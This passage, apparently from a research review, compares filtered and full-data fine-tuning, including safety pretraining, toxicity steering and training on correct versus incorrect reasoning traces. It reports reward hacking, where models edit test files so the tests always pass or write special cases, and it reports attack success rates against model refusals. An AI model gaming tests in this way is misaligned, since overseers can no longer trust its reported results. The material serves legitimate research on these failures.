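| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on clean data is less toxic than the model trained with 4chan data by 8 and 15 points, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues. After DPO, it is more toxic by 11 and 17 points. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity, also works better on the model trained with 4chan data. The differences after SFT are only about two points, so this experiment gives little reason to add toxic data if SFT is the only later treatment.

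Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples of toxicity to represent it distinctly. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations identified toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data. But the 10% mixture also contained about two billion more tokens than the clean dataset, and no model was trained with that many extra tokens from another source. Informal conversation without the abuse might also have helped. The team chose the 10% mixture because it did best under steering, which makes the steering results look slightly better than they should, although DPO also did better with 5% forum data than with none.

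Strong steering lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 2.6 but raised its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. The clean model's loss rose less, from 2.60 to 2.88. An automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the strongly steered 10% model and 46% against the clean one. That gap has a standard error of about five points, so it could be due to chance.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering alone could make a later safety measure worse. They scored web text from 0 to 5 for potential harm and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They then instruction-tuned all the models with examples of refusing harmful requests, and afterwards fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. The mathematics is harmless, but this kind of training tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests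 succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks, % |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1 |
| The same, plus educational text about why the requests are harmful | 20.0 |

Maini and colleagues attribute the five-point rise after filtering to the fact that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but keeping only the safest text also removes plenty of useful material, and a comparison with a random subset of equal size would have shown whether this loss mattered. The later improvements are much larger, but they come from adding new text that demonstrates good behaviour, so they are evidence for adding such text rather than for or against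 filtering.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the tests measure different things. The toxicity experiments mostly measure what a model writes when nobody asks for anything harmful. *Safety Pretraining* measures whether a model keeps refusing after further training. A model that rarely writes abuse on its own can still write it when asked.

Filtering seems to last better when the aim is to withhold knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from pretraining data, and the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores. A little training can undo a refusal, but to restore filtered knowledge an attacker has to supply the missing facts, or at least enough related facts for the model to work them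 out.

### Keeping everything and labelling it

Conditional training suggests that full-data training suffers more from missing reward information than from the bad samples themselves. Maini and colleagues developed this idea by inserting a warning marker at random points in unsafe pretraining text. At test time, they used a search procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to the marker. Combining this method with the rewritten text, refusals and educational material cut the attack success rate to about 8% after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning.

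*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts the label after the text instead of before it. The researchers split documents into short segments, and a small classifier labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe". The text ends after an "unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied when the labels appeared. In the attack below, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

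| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in fine-tuning | Harmful continuations, % |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 64.2 |
| yes | no | 65.5 |
| no | yes | 17.7 |
| yes | yes | 7.5 |

The underlying documents are the same in every row, so loss of data can't explain the differences. Verdicts in pretraining didn't help unless fine-tuning also taught the model to use them in its answers. Fine-tuning with verdicts alone produced 47 of the 57 points of improvement, so labelling the responses in an SFT dataset may be worthwhile for teams that can't repeat pretraining. However, the protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. After the team fine-tuned it on harmful examples, 79.5% of harmful requests succeeded. This fell to 7% when the team also mixed in a little of the original fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict.

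### What a filter leaves behind

Even after a filter removes every harmful example, the remaining data can contain the facts a model needs to construct one. To show this, Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Asking what a drug does is allowed, even if it causes heart failure, because a patient may need to know, but asking which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful. The team trained small models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens, then taught them to refuse the harmful questions.

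One filter removed every text that goes from a dangerous effect to its cause. The model could still work out the answers, since it had read statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" and had learned from harmless examples how to reverse them. It gave the harmful answer in 30.6% of attempts when the attacker supplied the first word or marker of the response, and in 43.2% after some harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings gave higher rates of 43% and 62%, presumably because the warnings still stated the connection.

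A stricter filter removed every mention of a dangerous effect and brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. This drop may reflect missing knowledge rather than damage to general ability, because the permitted questions include ones about dangerous side effects, which the filter had removed from the training data. If these questions make up a third of the test, getting all of them wrong would by itself reduce accuracy to about 49%.

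Filtering by success has a different weakness, because it can't remove samples that succeed by cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer in a program, but it can also edit the file that tests the program. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, for instance by changing the test so that it always returned "true".

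In a case like this, filtering can make the training set worse than the full pool. Suppose 1% of the responses to a set of hard problems pass by cheating, 9% pass honestly and the rest fail. Removing the failures raises the share of cheating in the training set from 1% to 10%. In *Countdown-Code*, almost all the solutions passed, so the filter barely changed this share.

After SFT on the filtered solutions, the models hardly ever cheated. But when Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with GRPO, rewarding them for passing the tests, Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. It did not learn to cheat when trained with GRPO alone. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat with or without the SFT stage. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the cheating solutions, because the models that went through SFT also learned from 15,000 honest ones.

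A second experiment better isolates the effect of the cheating examples. The team fixed the SFT dataset at 2,000 solutions and replaced honest solutions with cheating ones until these made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the dataset. Higher proportions led to earlier cheating in all three models tested. The proportion of cheating examples also seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after SFT on the large dataset, which had nearly 200 cheating examples, but about 80% of the time after SFT on 2,000 solutions with only 100 cheating examples.

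Even a perfect check of the final answer can miss something. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case. The model wrote one 28% of the time. They sampled repeatedly to find solutions without special cases, removed any remaining cheats with a language-model judge and manual checks, and kept 146 examples.

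Fine-tuning on these honest answers with the original prompt made the model cheat less than before. When the instruction to pass the tests was removed from the prompt, fine-tuning on the same answers made the model cheat more. This increased cheating nearly as much as fine-tuning only on examples of cheating with the original prompt.

The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. Half of the reasoning traces mention the tests, and 32% include an intention to pass them. With the original prompt, the model learns nothing new from this, because the instruction already accounts for it. Without the instruction, the traces mention tests much more than the model normally would, so SFT makes such reasoning more common. This is the implicit reward from the theory of full-data SFT, and filtering the answers doesn't remove it. The effect also depends on how often the model cheated before training.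 GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples, although still more than after training with the original prompt. Azarbal and other colleagues have since proposed reversing the swap by generating responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training on them under a more permissive one.

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which the text left after filtering has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that if a model told to love cats writes lists of random numbers, another model fine-tuned on those lists can also come to prefer cats, even after a filter removes everything except the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves computing resources during fine-tuning by freezing a model's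 weights and training a small addition to them. Its rank determines how much the addition can express.

In their tests on open models, the transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B named wolves as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training. It was then trained on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, using its usual system prompt and a LoRA rank of 32. Afterwards, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. A test that used a different prompt from training could therefore miss the trait almost completely. These traits are most likely to survive a filter when developers use LoRA for SFT and keep the same system prompt in training and use, as they often do.

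## Experiments on correct and incorrect reasoning traces

Filters can also discard useful material, and researchers have tested this most directly on reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers often fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on traces from a stronger one, the teacher, which is called distillation. They usually keep only the traces that end in the right answer. This is filtered SFT with the correctness of the final answer as the reward. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of ways to prepare distillation data, calls it filtering by teacher correctness. It can remove more than half of the data. For the training set in *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a teacher attempted 1,800 economics problems, and the researchers kept only the 868 that it answered correctly.

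A reasoning trace can reach the right answer and still be poor training data. When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes give it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the generator, problems and filter the same and varied only whether the generator was given the answer. Training a strong reasoning model on its own answer-conditioned traces sharply lowered its accuracy, even though every trace had passed the filter. Other teams have tested whether traces with wrong answers can be good training data.

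### Three training sets on five models

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems from OpenMathReasoning and multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects from MMLU. They labelled a reasoning trace positive if its answer matched the reference and negative otherwise, and discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens. They then fine-tuned five models on the positives, the negatives, or both (the "full" arm). The scores below are averages after training on mathematics. General reasoning covers MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

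| Model | Maths: base | Full | Positive | Negative | General: base | Full | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 51.7 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.95 | 52.66 | 53.51 | 53.48 | 44.49 | 65.60 | 51.44 | 66.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.3 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 76.7 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.7 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 80.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
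| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 22.2 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 51.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

On mathematics, the full and positive-only arms differ by less than three points, which is too small a gap to interpret. A quarter of the mathematics average comes from AMC, a competition test with 40 problems, and the team sampled one answer per problem. On general reasoning, the full arm leads by 9 to 15 points for every model. It also leads by one to ten points on tests of planning and medical knowledge.

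Training on MMLU gives a different picture.

| Model | General: full | Positive | Negative | Maths: full | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 | 54.4 | 52.1 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.75 | 75.19 | 71.00 | 61.8 | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.4 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 14.0 |

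When models train on general reasoning, removing incorrect traces improves the in-domain scores of the two largest models by 2.4 and 4.0 points. On mathematics, which is now out-of-domain, training on all traces beats training on only correct ones by at most 1.5 points. Keeping incorrect traces therefore has a large benefit when models train on mathematics and are tested on general reasoning, but almost none in the reverse case.

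The arms also differ in size. The paper's appendix reports 7,200 mathematics traces and 17,400 MMLU traces, split equally between positives and negatives. These must be totals for the full arm, because the error analysis covers 3,660 mathematics negatives and 8,697 MMLU negatives. Each of the other arms therefore had half as much data. Every run lasted 20 epochs with the same batch size, so those arms also had half as many updates. Even the full arm isn't quite full-data SFT, because a raw pool would rarely split evenly.

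The full arm's lead over positive-only could thus come from the negatives or from twice as much training. But the negative-only arm is the same size as positive-only, and after mathematics training it scored within a point of the full arm on general reasoning for every model, so a shortage of traces can't explain why positive-only did so badly there.

### How incorrect were the negatives?

Tian and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to classify the error in each negative trace. For mathematics, it attributed 2,599 of 3,660 cases (71%) to faulty evaluation, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or the checking script failed to recognise a correct one. If these labels are right, the mathematics experiment mostly compared two sets of correct traces. For MMLU, only 23% of the negatives were attributed to faulty evaluation, and the negatives' advantage over positives outside the training domain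 averaged two points or less. The biggest reported benefit of negative traces came from mathematics, where a smaller share of them seems to have been incorrect than in MMLU.

Labels from one classifier are not conclusive, but answer format is a plausible alternative explanation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on MMLU and 0.5% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten or so options would give about 10%, so the scoring script must often have failed to find an answer. Mathematics positives are the traces whose answers a script could match easily, and a model trained only on those may be more likely to answer a multiple-choice question with a value instead of a letter. Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.7% on MMLU-Pro after training on mathematics positives, 53.7% after training on mathematics negatives, and 53.2% after training on correct answers to MMLU's own multiple-choice questions. It would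 be surprising if mistakes in mathematics prepared the model better than correct answers did. Counting the unreadable answers from each arm would test the format explanation.

Tian and colleagues propose instead that training on positives overfits the model to narrow solution templates. Their checkpoint results don't fit this explanation well. Overfitting should have lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score as training on mathematics positives continued, but the score rose from 30.3% after 5 epochs to 32.7% after 20.

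A larger experiment found no such gap. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, producing 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces. Models trained only on the incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the standard loss, scored 50.6% on MMLU-Pro with correct traces and 48.7% with incorrect ones. The same base model had scored only 32.7% with Tian and colleagues' positives, so their positive-only result looks unusually weak, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different problems and training settings.

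### Reweighting without a filter

Tian and colleagues' own method, GLOW (Gain-based LOss Weighting), trains on the full arm and never looks at the labels. From the second epoch, it weights each trace by

$$w_i = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_i)\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much the loss on that trace fell since the previous epoch, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from zero to one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. With $\beta = 12$, a trace whose loss has stopped falling gets a weight of $0.5\alpha$, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets $0.23\alpha$. Training therefore concentrates on traces the model is slow to fit. Early on, these are mostly negatives, which make up 75% to 80% of the most heavily weighted examples at the peak.

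The comparison between GLOW and plain SFT is much cleaner, because both use the same traces and number of epochs. Across five models, two training sets and three groups of tests, GLOW had the higher average in all 30 cases, by a mean of about two points. However, after MMLU training, positive-only SFT, which filters out the incorrect traces, still beat GLOW on general reasoning for three of the five models.

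### When correct traces are clearly better

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared training on correct traces, incorrect traces and, where available, human-written solutions across four tasks. The teacher was Gemma-2-27B-IT. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent.

| Task | Traces per model-written set | Human solutions | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
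|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 6,000 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 594 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 354 | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | 7,131 | none | 16 | 36 |

Each score is the best that a run reached on the test set at any checkpoint, which overstates performance in every condition. The ranking on MATH is still reliable. Over five random seeds, training on incorrect traces averaged 18.3% and training on correct ones averaged 22.3%, with standard deviations below one point.

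The gap between correct and incorrect traces is largest on Countdown, the number puzzle also used in *Countdown-Code*. Llama-3.1-8B also scored far higher after training on correct traces (38% against 21%), as did Qwen2.5-1.5B (34% against 18%). Chandra and colleagues point out that the task needs an exact sequence of operations. In one failed trace, the teacher tries to subtract 6 from 63 to reach 57, never finds a way to make 6, and submits an expression that equals 31. The arithmetic in such a trace may all be correct, but the student gets no example of a successful search. Training on incorrect traces still helped somewhat, since Gemma-2-2B scored only 6% with four worked examples in the prompt and no training.

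None of these runs trained on the correct and incorrect traces together, so the experiment doesn't test SFT on all samples. It shows that the two kinds of trace can differ greatly in value, and that the difference depends on the task.

### Adding incorrect traces to correct ones

Two other papers did compare training on all traces with training on only the correct ones, and they reached opposite results. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to make reasoning models less long-winded. They had a model write traces for 1,000 hard problems, then cut each trace to the shortest opening that let a second, plainer model find the answer, or kept the whole trace if no opening was enough. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME25 and 53.3% on HMMT25, two competition tests, while training on the 421 correct ones gave 43.3% and 33.3%.

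Each test has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems and six. The paper describes averaging 16 attempts per problem, but every score in this comparison is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt. If so, the standard error of each gap is about 13 points. The untuned model's scores, 73.3% and 40.0%, closely match those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the paper's main results. In those results, the full method scores 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25. The HMMT25 score is close to the correct-only arm's 33.3%, so the 20-point gap may be mostly chance.

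*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025) reports a strong benefit from filtering. Its method, ReGiFT, fine-tunes a model on reasoning traces from SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, and tests it on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. Some BBQ passages contain the answer, and when a passage doesn't, the model should reply "Not in background". The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over questions about age, religion and nationality.

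| Training set | Answer missing, % correct | Answer present, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 71.0 |
| All traces | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces only | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Incorrect traces only | 13.5 | 15.7 |

Full-data SFT improved on the untuned model, but filtering added another 20 and 12 points. Models trained only on incorrect traces performed very poorly on questions with a clear answer, probably because SQuAD-v2 also contains unanswerable questions. Many of the teacher's mistakes are therefore likely to be answering when it should have declined, or declining when it should have answered. A student trained only on such mistakes can learn the reverse of the right rule. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are scattered over many values, so they offer no comparable rule to learn.

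### Testing the explanations

The most common explanation for the value of incorrect traces is that they contain many valid steps. In one of Tian and colleagues' incorrect traces, the model calculates a car's average speed from a graph. It takes each unit on the vertical axis as 40 miles instead of 20, then counts the hours, finds the total distance and divides correctly, giving 64 miles per hour instead of 32. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten of Gemma's incorrect traces and found that six had only minor problems. Four of the ten correct traces they inspected had faulty reasoning.

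They also tested the idea by replacing correct MATH traces with deliberately absurd ones full of invented formulas. Accuracy fell from 23% with none replaced to 18% with a quarter, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% with all of them, so valid steps evidently matter here. Yu, Liang and colleagues add that student models don't simply memorise wrong answers. After training on incorrect traces, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, almost as high as the 36.4% with correct traces.

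But valid steps aren't always necessary. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces of a standard search algorithm. In one version of the data, they kept the correct paths but swapped the traces between mazes, so each trace was unrelated to its maze. With 500,000 examples in each set, the swapped traces gave 83.3% accuracy on mazes like those in training, compared with 79.9% for unswapped traces and 10.0% for paths without traces. On a smaller dataset, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but it recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A consistent format may therefore matter more than meaning in this setting. Since the final answers were always correct, the result provides little evidence about traces that end in wrong answers. Results on question answering are also mixed.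 In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), incorrect traces worked best on one dataset, correct traces on another, and training without traces on a third.

Final-answer accuracy may also miss some of the harm. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a medical model before and after distillation on 784 questions that both versions answered correctly. Of the steps that could be judged, 22.1% were wrong before distillation and 37.5% after.

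**Closeness to the student's own style** can explain why model-written traces beat human solutions, but it explains little about the difference between correct and incorrect traces. In Chandra and colleagues' MATH experiment, Gemma-2-2B's starting loss was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on correct traces and 0.58 on incorrect ones. It was also only 0.59 on the absurd traces, yet training on those ruined the model. Gemma-2-2B also learned less from its own incorrect traces (15%) than from the larger model's (19%), though its own must have been closer to its style.

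The team tested this directly by having the teacher paraphrase the human solutions. Paraphrasing raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, but perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model, only fell from 4.00 to 3.87. In the example the paper prints, the paraphrase also adds a closing "Final Answer" line in the format the test prompt requests, and that line may account for some of the gain.

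The evidence for diversity is weaker. Tian and colleagues sorted the negatives into 22 kinds of error but didn't classify the positives similarly, so the count is not evidence that negatives are more varied. They did find that models trained on mathematics negatives were about 36% less certain of each next token while reasoning, as measured by entropy, which may reflect wider exploration or just a poorer fit. Yu, Liang and colleagues varied the number of problems while keeping the total number of sampled traces fixed, and found almost no difference between 500 problems with 128 samples each and 16,000 problems with four each. All of those traces had passed a correctness filter, so the result concerns variety in problems rather than in reasoning.

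The loss of hard problems is a more convincing drawback of filtering in some cases. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the teacher could solve only 768 problems unaided, and training on those traces left AIME accuracy at 59.9%, against a baseline of 60.6%. Accuracy rose by more than four points when the training set also included traces where the teacher received hints on problems it had failed. However, these added traces were repaired, and they also made the dataset larger. In *Hint Tuning*, filtering mostly removed long traces on difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

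Chandra and colleagues' results also hint that the difficulty of the problems matters. For MATH, they tried to take one correct and one incorrect trace for the same problem, and the correct traces gave better results. For GSM8K, they had incorrect traces for only 594 problems, presumably harder ones, and drew the 594 correct traces at random from a much larger set. GSM8K was the only task on which incorrect traces did better for Gemma-2-2B, by two points. That difference could be chance, but we would expect it if difficulty mattered. Hard problems can't be essential to every gain, because Yu, Liang and colleagues improved models by training them only on problems that the models already solved at least seven times out of eight.

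The simplest explanation is that keeping incorrect traces provides more data. Only some of the experiments can rule it out.

| Experiment | Sets compared | Size-matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 7,200 mixed, about 3,600 correct | no |
| Tian and colleagues | about 3,600 incorrect, about 3,600 correct | yes |
| Yu, Liang and colleagues | 25,778 incorrect, 22,222 correct | nearly |
| Yu, Liang and colleagues | 512 correct, with or without 2,560 incorrect | no |
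| Chandra and colleagues | similar numbers of incorrect and correct | yes, or nearly |
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 mixed, 421 correct | no |
| Kabra and colleagues | all, correct only, incorrect only | sizes not reported |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | 500,000 swapped, 500,000 proper | yes |

The missing sizes probably don't matter for ReGiFT. Kabra and colleagues also trained on random fractions of the correct traces, and training on a fifth of them gave an average score of 88.4%, compared with 88.1% for all the correct traces. If quantity has so little effect, the harm from training on the full set must come from its incorrect traces. Fan and colleagues similarly found little difference between 200 and 2,000 examples, but they used a different model and test, so it would still have been worth training on a random set of 421 traces.

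Quantity could matter much more when correct traces are scarce. In Yu, Liang and colleagues' experiment, adding 2,560 incorrect traces to 512 correct ones raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average mathematics accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%, and the benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. Both runs lasted 15 epochs, so the model trained on the larger set also received six times as many updates. Swapping incorrect traces for correct ones at a fixed dataset size, as Hou and colleagues did with rollouts, would separate the effect of correctness from that of quantity. The uncontrolled comparison is still useful to a team with only 512 correct traces, which can't make that swap and can only choose whether to add the incorrect ones.

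## Experiments that compare SFT with online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning trains on both correct and incorrect answers, and usually on far more of them than SFT. It also draws new samples from the model as the model changes. GRPO, the most widely used online method for reasoning, discards some of its data during training, which raises the question of how much of GRPO's advantage SFT could recover by training on well-chosen samples.

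### How GRPO filters its own data

GRPO weights each response by how many standard deviations its reward is from its group's mean. The weights below are for a group of eight responses, a common size, with a verifier that gives rewards of one or zero.

| Correct responses in the group | Weight on each correct response | Weight on each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to weight | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
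| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to weight |

In the first and last rows, every weight is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the group has $G$ responses, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Pass rate | Chance of no gradient, 4 responses | Chance of no gradient, 8 responses |
|---|---|---|
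| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% |

RFT removes incorrect responses, while GRPO removes whole prompts and keeps the incorrect responses to the prompts that remain. GRPO's filter also changes as the model learns, because a hard prompt starts to contribute a gradient when the model first solves it and stops once the model always solves it. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tracked this on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty. Between 26% and 29% of groups had no gradient in the first 25 steps, compared with 61% to 70% in the last 25.

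Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested which part of this filter matters. They started from Reinforce, a plain policy gradient method that gives correct answers a weight of +1 and incorrect ones −1, so it lowers the probability of every response in an all-wrong group. Dropping the all-wrong groups raised the training reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct substantially. Dropping the all-correct groups had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation after both kinds of group were removed. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce comes from ignoring prompts the model can't solve.

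The variant that subtracts the group's mean from each reward doesn't fit this conclusion. It also gives all-wrong groups a weight of zero, so it should have helped too, but it didn't improve the reward. The variants also weight mixed groups differently. With one correct response out of four, subtracting the mean gives weights of +1.5 and −0.5, while dropping the uniform groups leaves them at +1 and −1. The filter probably explains part of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, but this experiment doesn't show that it explains most of it.

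### Filtered SFT on fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues also compared GRPO with RAFT, which repeatedly samples from the current model and fine-tunes it on the correct responses. They drew 1,024 prompts per iteration from about 860,000 math problems, sampled four responses to each, and tuned every method. The scores are averages over three math benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
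|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT trains only on correct answers, and it achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. RAFT++ did better than RAFT and roughly matched GRPO on the Qwen model. When a method makes several updates on each batch, the model moves away from the version that wrote the samples. RAFT++ corrects for this by multiplying each token's loss term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio as PPO does. Using the ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so limiting how far each batch can move the model made about as much difference as the gap between RAFT and GRPO.

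RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy. As the model becomes more certain of its answers, it explores fewer alternatives and finds fewer new solutions. When they let the probability of correct responses rise further before clipping, the Llama model's entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved late in training. Raising this limit is therefore another way to preserve exploration, besides training on incorrect samples.

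In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one model only to make its correct responses more likely and another only to make its incorrect responses less likely. Both trained on the 7,500 problems in MATH, using responses sampled from the current model throughout. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a problem in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

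| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

It seems strange that a model could improve this much without ever being told to repeat a correct answer. But the expected gradient over all of a model's own fresh samples is zero, so the correct and incorrect parts must cancel:

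$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{incorrect}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

On average, raising the probability of correct responses is the same update as lowering the probability of incorrect ones. The two models can differ only because real batches are noisy and each batch is used for several updates.

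The noise is worst on prompts the model has already mastered. If all eight responses are correct, training on correct responses is full-data SFT on the model's own samples. It has no effect on average, but each update favours the sampled solutions over equally good ones that weren't sampled. Training on incorrect responses has no effect on such a prompt, and neither does GRPO. This noise probably explains much of the lost diversity, since the base model already solved 63% of MATH test problems and training went through the same problems many times. On AIME, the differences at 256 attempts are only two or three of the 30 problems, but the drop from 96.9 to 91.2 on MATH is much harder to attribute to chance.

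Correct-only training can also fail to improve accuracy on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, which omits the long reasoning of its "thinking" mode. GRPO and incorrect-only training both raised its MATH score to about 94%, close to its score in thinking mode, but correct-only training did not improve it. They suggest that correct-only training reinforced the style the model was already using, which kept it from switching to the better one.

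Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) go further than Xiong and colleagues. In *RL in Name Only?*, they argue that GRPO is essentially filtered SFT repeated on fresh samples. A language model's state is the text so far, and GRPO gives every token in a response the same share of the reward. GRPO therefore doesn't distinguish the steps that earned the reward from the others, and the problem reduces to choosing one whole response to a prompt. To test this, they replaced GRPO's weights with constants and trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on the number puzzle Countdown. All their SFT variants keep GRPO's filter on prompts.

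| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Incorrect responses only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, with opposite signs | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |

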